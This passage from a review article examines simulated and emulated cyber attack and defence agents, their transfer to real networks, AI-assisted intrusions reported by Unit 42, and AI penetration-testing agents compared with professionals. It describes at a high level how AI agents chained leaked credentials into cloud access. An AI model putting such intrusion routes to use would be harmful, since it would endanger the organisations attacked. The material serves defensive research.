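The two learned policies differed in how realistic their training alerts were. One trained with perfect alerts and overreacted on the real software, where ordinary work also set off alarms. The other trained with a 1 percent rate of false and missed alerts, which reduced its losses by 56 percent against the guided attack and 40 percent against the exploratory one. The real software's false alert rate was higher, at about 3.3 percent for each type of attack step every time the system checked. Every automated defender still did worse against the guided attack than no defence, because it disrupted the network more than Lore did. Only five people took part as human operators, so their scores are rough.

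The team also found unplanned mismatches between the simulator and the range. A defender in the simulator could shut the attacker out completely, but defenders in the range could neither see nor remove the intruder on the foothold because somebody had forgotten to install monitoring software there. One type of warning never reached the defenders. The agents' records listed every order as successful, even though some failed when a message queue was full.

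Lore also malfunctioned for several rounds, which nearly led to a false result because the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed the fault only when a defender that did nothing performed very well. From then on, they ran Lore without a defender at the start of each day. Tests of attackers need a similar check, because an agent may appear to beat a defence that wasn't switched on.

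The study doesn't measure how well learned attacks transfer, because Lore is not a policy trained in the simulator. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of red agents, with a success rate over many episodes on real software.

### The cost of real software

Such tests are rare mainly because they are slow. *NASimEmu* ran 256 simulated networks in parallel and completed 204,800 steps in about six minutes. A full training run of 200 such rounds, about 41 million steps, took 20 hours on two processor cores.

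An emulator is far slower than a simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trained a defender on eight emulated machines, where it acted once every five seconds and a 100-step episode lasted about eight minutes. At that pace, 41 million steps would take six and a half years. Running 256 copies at once would cut this to just over nine days, but would require 2,560 virtual machines if each copy used ten, as in the *NASimEmu* test. Nyberg and colleagues' range was slower still, with 30 seconds between checks. They trained their agents in a simulator for 2 million steps, which would have taken nearly two years in the range.

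Du and Kiekintveld avoided most of this slow training by having the defending agent learn its own model of the network. The agent learns from experience on the emulated machines to predict what each action will do, and practises mostly on episodes generated by the model. Within three days, which allows at most about 52,000 real steps, its losses fell to roughly half those of two other reinforcement learning methods with the same computing budget. It faced only two scripted attackers. The same approach could in principle train a red agent, although a learned model can contain artefacts of its own.

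Emulated scenarios also take effort to set up and maintain, which *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) lists as a drawback of *NASimEmu*. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) estimates that building a new research environment can take a year or more, and that the result may still not be realistic enough for agents to transfer to a real network.

That extra work can reveal what a simulator misses. *COHORT* (2026) points out that simulators can't show the side effects of real configuration changes, because they only apply the changes their rules describe. One example is the defender whose commands ended up in a monitoring system's records, along with a new password.

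### What an emulator still leaves out

An emulator runs real software, but its users, traffic and settings are made up. Du and Kiekintveld's test bed, which they call an "operational network", is an emulated company with simulated employees.

*Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (Hürten, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the background can matter. The team built an emulator, with no matching simulator, that runs a small company network in containers. Simulated employees browse the web and use a file server. The team designed the emulator to train reinforcement learning agents later, but so far they have used it to test only an attack detector, a neural network that classifies connections.

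The detector reached an F1 score of 0.88 on traffic like its training data. It still scored 0.82 when the delays between actions were more realistic and attacks made up a much smaller share of the traffic. Its score fell to 0.27 in another version of the network with the same attack scenario. In that version, browsers kept sending harmless requests to a name server that couldn't answer them, and these requests made up about 90 percent of all connections.

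A red agent could have the same problem in reverse. If it learns to hide in one company's traffic, the same moves may be obvious in another's, even if every exploit works on both networks.

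## What simulated attackers tell defenders about real ones

A red agent can find an attack that works on real machines but that no intruder would try. How much defenders can learn from it therefore also depends on how closely it behaves like real intruders. Intruders are changing too, as some now leave most of the work to AI agents.

### How recent intruders got in

Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe a break-in that they investigated for Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A human attacker used AI agents to get through the victim's defences in less than ten hours. Cruz and colleagues estimate that human operators would have needed about two weeks. If that means ten working days of eight hours, the agents were about eight times as fast.

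According to the timeline in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker entered through a public interface meant for other programs. One agent mapped the internal services, while others searched the company's code and found passwords and access tokens that programmers had left there. The tokens gave access to the system where the company kept its secrets, including its administrators' credentials. The attacker then misused the company's software-building system to get keys to its cloud accounts, and used those keys to run the company's AI services. A control on code changes blocked an attempt to plant backdoors.

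None of this required an unknown software flaw. A designer could enter most of the route in CyberBattleSim as one remote attack, several leaked credentials and a few connections. An agent or a planner could have found that a token in a code repository led to the cloud accounts, but only if the designer had known about the token.

Other cases look similar. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) tracked campaigns in which AI agents broke in with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) puts their number at more than ten between July and September 2026 and reports that each began with a vulnerable web application. In one, the AI was active for 140 minutes and ran about 800 different commands, or one every 10.5 seconds. When a person was in control, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds.

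Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used Cairn, an open-source framework for AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), they ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to or retrieved data from ten of them. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) describes an espionage operation against more than 30 targets that Anthropic disrupted in 2025.

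These accounts are good evidence that intruders chain familiar weaknesses together, as red agents do. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because investigators see only the intrusions that somebody noticed, and Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks.

### Where red agents differ from human intruders

A red agent's goal is a reward that someone wrote before training. C-CyberBattleSim offers three such goals, and some researchers vary the goal between episodes. Human intruders can change their aims when they find something better. The attacker in Unit 42's case demanded a ransom, took over the company's AI services and had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's security. Unit 42 first called this a ransomware attack, which normally means that the attacker encrypted data, but corrected the term the next day (Cornelißen, 2026, *Zehn Stunden, fünf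 Agenten, kein Zero-Day*).

A simulator can reward several goals if its designer thinks of them, and it can also make an attacker change its plan. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) mentions RedSwitch, a scripted attacker that explores like Meander and then heads for the target like B-line. However, RedSwitch makes this change after a random number of steps, regardless of what it has found.

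Patience is harder to model. Simulated episodes often last a few hundred steps, whereas some intruders stay hidden for long periods, as BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports. Discounting also makes agents impatient. If a step stands for one minute, a month of waiting takes 43,200 steps, and a reward keeps half its value over that time only if

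$$\gamma = 0.5^{1/43{,}200} \approx 0.999984.$$

With a more typical discount factor of 0.99, a reward a month away is worth practically nothing. A designer could add a single action that skips a month, but waiting helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as an administrator signing in or a defender losing interest. *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (2025) describes NASim's scenarios as completely static and CyberBattleSim's layout as fixed, so an agent in either one has little to wait for.

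Many real intrusions are too quick for this to matter. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* reports that the average time from entry to data theft fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024, and that one case in five took less than an hour.

Simulators usually represent fear of detection as a penalty for noisy actions, and DYNAS adds a level of suspicion that builds up. But the names of simulated attackers can be misleading. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the "stealthy" and "aggressive" attackers follow the same script and differ only in their reward tables, which change how the learning defender sees them. The "careful" attacker in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (2023) surveys the whole network before it chooses an attack. It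 plans carefully, but its survey could be very noisy on a monitored network.

A person who is caught may lose months of preparation or go to prison, while a red agent loses only points. A designer can model the human's risk with a large penalty. If an attack earns 100 points nine times out of ten and otherwise exposes the attacker, it is worth trying as long as the penalty for exposure is less than 900 points. One reward scheme described earlier deducts only 80 points for hitting a trap, so its agent should take much bigger risks than an intruder who fears arrest. Designers have to guess the right penalty, which would differ between a criminal and a state-backed spy. Real intruders who use AI agents also have less to lose, because a failed attempt wastes less of their own time.

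Most simulators leave out deceiving staff because the attacker starts with a foothold in the network. Real intruders create fake job portals and hold fake interviews to get employees to install malicious software, according to BusinessWorld. A designer could add a "deceive an employee" action with a success probability, but the agent would not learn how to persuade anyone. An emulator can do slightly better. Holm and Helgeson's *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* notes that Lore, the attack tool from the Swedish tests, can send deceptive emails inside its own cyber range.

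Simulators can represent legitimate tools more easily. Signing in with a stolen credential is one of the three basic moves in CyberBattleSim, and a designer can represent a secrets store as a machine that holds many credentials. The ordinary activity that hides such a sign-in is harder to simulate. Green agents in CybORG and PrimAITE can generate some of it, but their behavior may not match that of a particular company's staff.

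### People and agents on the same network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, compared professionals and AI agents on the same working university network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. The ten professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The agents were language models rather than policies trained in a simulator, so the study is better evidence about automated attackers in general than about red agents.

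The score for each weakness depended on its severity and on how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows some of the results. ARTEMIS, the team's own system, uses a supervising model to start helper agents. Codex and CyAgent are existing systems.

| Tester | Weaknesses submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
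| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten people. When a scan turned up several promising machines, ARTEMIS investigated them in parallel, while one person noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. But ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best people were more likely to use it to get further into the network. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a minor fault in a remote-control tool but missed a way to take over the machines behind it.

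The tools also mattered. Eight of the ten people found that takeover, which required a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that people had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

The ten people found 49 distinct weaknesses between them, and none found more than 13. One attacker's findings, human or program, are therefore a very incomplete guide to what others might find. This is a good reason to train several red agents with different rewards, though it doesn't show that the agents would differ in the same ways as people.

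The study provides little evidence about stealth. The IT department knew about the test and approved flagged actions that it would normally have blocked, so neither the people nor the agents had much reason to hide. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, and the models date from 2025.

Other researchers record human attackers to model them. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), 19 or 20 skilled attackers per experiment spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes one participant who made little progress and interacted more and more with the experiment's psychological triggers towards the end. Fatigue and frustration may explain this, or the participant may simply have come across the triggers late.

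An earlier experiment, the Tularosa study, gave professional attackers identical copies of a simulated network for two days. According to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), deception affected their ability to make progress towards real targets. *PsybORG+* (2024) adds this kind of human weakness to CybORG, so its simulated attackers can waste time trying passwords from decoy files. A simulator can model human mistakes, but researchers need records of real people to determine how often simulated attackers should make them.

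Matching people's average score would not be enough to show that a simulated attacker behaves like a human one. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) tested 80 people and two kinds of learning defender against the same DQN attacker. The people were more likely to defend a machine again after a success than after a failure, while the learning defenders didn't adapt in this way. Human and simulated attackers could also differ in habits that an average score doesn't show.

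### Choosing what to repair

An attack path found in a simulator shows that the attack is possible under the simulator's rules. How likely the attack is depends on who wants to break in and what they would try first, which the simulator doesn't model. Defenders can still use the path to decide what to repair.

Terranova and colleagues suggested looking for the machines and weaknesses that agents use most. The four-machine network from earlier sections shows how this can go wrong. Without a penalty for noise, a trained agent always attacks the web server, so a count of its attacks would put the web server at the top of the list. Patching it would not protect the database, because the agent could switch to the credential route. A better method is to make each repair in the simulator and search for a route again:

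| Repair | Web-server route | Credential route |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the web server | Closed | Open |
| Delete the credential on the laptop | Open | Closed |
| Stop the database accepting the shared connection string | Closed | Closed |

Only the third repair protects the database on its own, although the company would have to give its programs another way to sign in. In a small network, a planner could find this answer without training. In a large one, an agent could suggest candidates for the defender to test in the same way.

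Unit 42's case shows why one credential can matter so much. The attacker used tokens in the company's code to reach its secrets store, and later set up at least five kinds of overlapping access: sign-in keys, small cloud programs, container settings, cloud identities and the software-building system. Removing the tokens beforehand would have blocked that route before the company had all these others to close.

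### Traces for training detectors

Simulated attacks can also supply labelled examples, because the simulator records every step the attacker takes. Gaudenzi, Nodari and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification*, used data from CyberBattleSim to train a classifier that recognises how far an attack has progressed. In their network, the attacker has to find a credential on one randomly chosen machine before it can enter another. The classifier labels the attacker as still looking for the credential, holding it, or having reached the target.

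The classifier sees a series of consecutive steps. For each step, its input lists which conditions for exploiting weaknesses are met, along with two signals that show whether the attacker has obtained the credential or reached the target. The neural network then produces an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ stages, and its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k + 1)}.$$

With three stages and no evidence for any of them, the uncertainty $u$ is 1. With 27 units of evidence for one stage and none for the others, $u$ falls to 3/30, or 0.1. A defender could act on answers with low uncertainty and pass the rest to an analyst.

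Ten standard classifiers used for comparison got between 58 and 83 percent of cases right. On clean data, the new classifier was usually more uncertain when it was wrong, as intended. The team then flipped 20 or 40 percent of the input at random. When the flipped values were in the two signals, the classifier's uncertainty no longer predicted its mistakes well. With heavy noise, its accuracy fell below the one in three expected from guessing.

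The result is a reasonable first test of the method but weak evidence that the method would work in a company. The two signals provide much of the information that a real detector would have to infer from logs. The data contain only the attacker's activity, as in a decoy system that nobody uses for work. Random errors are a poor substitute for new attacks, just as Zaro's altered attacks were.

Gaudenzi and colleagues didn't test the classifier on real logs, where it may do worse. Hürten and colleagues trained a detector on traffic from an emulated network, and its score collapsed when only the background traffic changed.

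An emulator produces real logs, but a detector trained on them may learn to recognise the attack tool instead of the attack. *AttackMate* (2026) explains that most such tools run each command in isolation and can't use programs that wait for typed input, whereas people tend to keep one session open and use interactive text editors. AttackMate imitates keystrokes, keeps sessions open, and can pause between steps and label each one with its ATT&CK category. It only follows scripts that people write, so it can't find new attack paths, but a tester could script a path that a red agent found in a simulator.

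The tool also has to be able to take over machines. Holm and Helgeson compared four automatic attack tools in 283 six-hour tests on a range of 56 machines. Lore took over more than 97 percent of the machines on average and Caldera 7 percent, while Infection Monkey and Deep Exploit took over none. Both researchers work for the agency that developed Lore, and no antivirus software was running, so these figures probably overstate Lore's ability. Yet all four tools set off similar numbers of alerts, except that Caldera set off more when it started with high privileges. The number of alerts was therefore a poor guide to how much of the network an attacker controlled.

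Detectors may also need examples of AI-run attacks. Cruz and colleagues found structured notes that the agents had used to pass information to one another. Such clues are useful now, but an attacker can easily remove them.

### The case for and against deployment

Speed is the main argument for letting a learned policy respond to attacks without waiting for a person. At the pace of the 140-minute attack, an intruder's agent runs almost 60 commands in the ten minutes an analyst might spend on one alert.

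The cost of mistakes is the main argument against it. Nyberg and colleagues counted the losses that the attacker caused separately from the disruption that the defender caused. The table shows both for tests with simulated employees:

| Defender | Guided attack: losses | Guided attack: disruption | Exploratory attack: losses | Exploratory attack: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
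| Learned policy | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Learned policy, trained with false and missed alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Both learned policies limited the attacker. They limited the guided attack better than people did, but caused far more disruption. People limited losses from the exploratory attack as well as the first learned policy did, with less than a tenth of the disruption.

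Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much a company values uninterrupted service. Against the guided attack, the better of the learned policies prevented 1,228 points of losses but caused 4,157 points of disruption. Losses would have to be weighted about 3.4 times as heavily for the policy to do better than no defence. That weighting might suit a company that guards secrets, but probably not a hospital that needs its machines running.

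False alerts would make matters worse over time. If each 30-second check has a 3.3 percent chance of raising a false alert for each type of attack step, the defender would get about 32 false alerts per type in an eight-hour day. Nyberg and colleagues also warn that automatic defenders could give attackers new openings. For example, an intruder might set off alarms on purpose to make the defender shut down the company's own machines.

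A company can get much of the speed without a learned policy. Unit 42 recommends prepared automatic responses that simultaneously cancel credentials, end sessions and isolate cloud accounts. An engineer can read such rules in advance and decide which machines they must never touch. The rules can still overreact, as Nyberg and colleagues' fixed rule did, but their mistakes are easier to predict. A learned policy would have to outperform well-designed rules to justify the extra risk, not just a rule that responds to every alert.

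*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a 2024 paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, stated that autonomous agents were still not used in practice, partly because their training was unrealistic. CybORG gives its defender a near-perfect view of the network, whereas the paper considered it realistic to have a 50 percent chance of noticing a new user account and only a 5 percent chance of noticing a new session. It also noted that agents fed with raw logs duplicate the work of existing detection tools. The DARPA programme CASTLE tries to narrow the gap between training and practice by requiring its contractors to show that their agents work on part of a real network.

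In September 2026, Nyberg and colleagues still described their approach as far from practical for a real organisation. Attacking agents have the same problem. Holm and Helgeson considered AutoPentest-DRL, a tool based on reinforcement learning, but left it out because its developers offer attacks on real networks only as a demonstration. These are researchers' judgements rather than a survey of commercial products, but they give a company little reason to let a learned policy control its network.

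Using simulated attacks to choose repairs is much less risky. An error in the simulator may lead an analyst to waste an afternoon on an attack route that doesn't exist, but it won't shut down anyone's machine.
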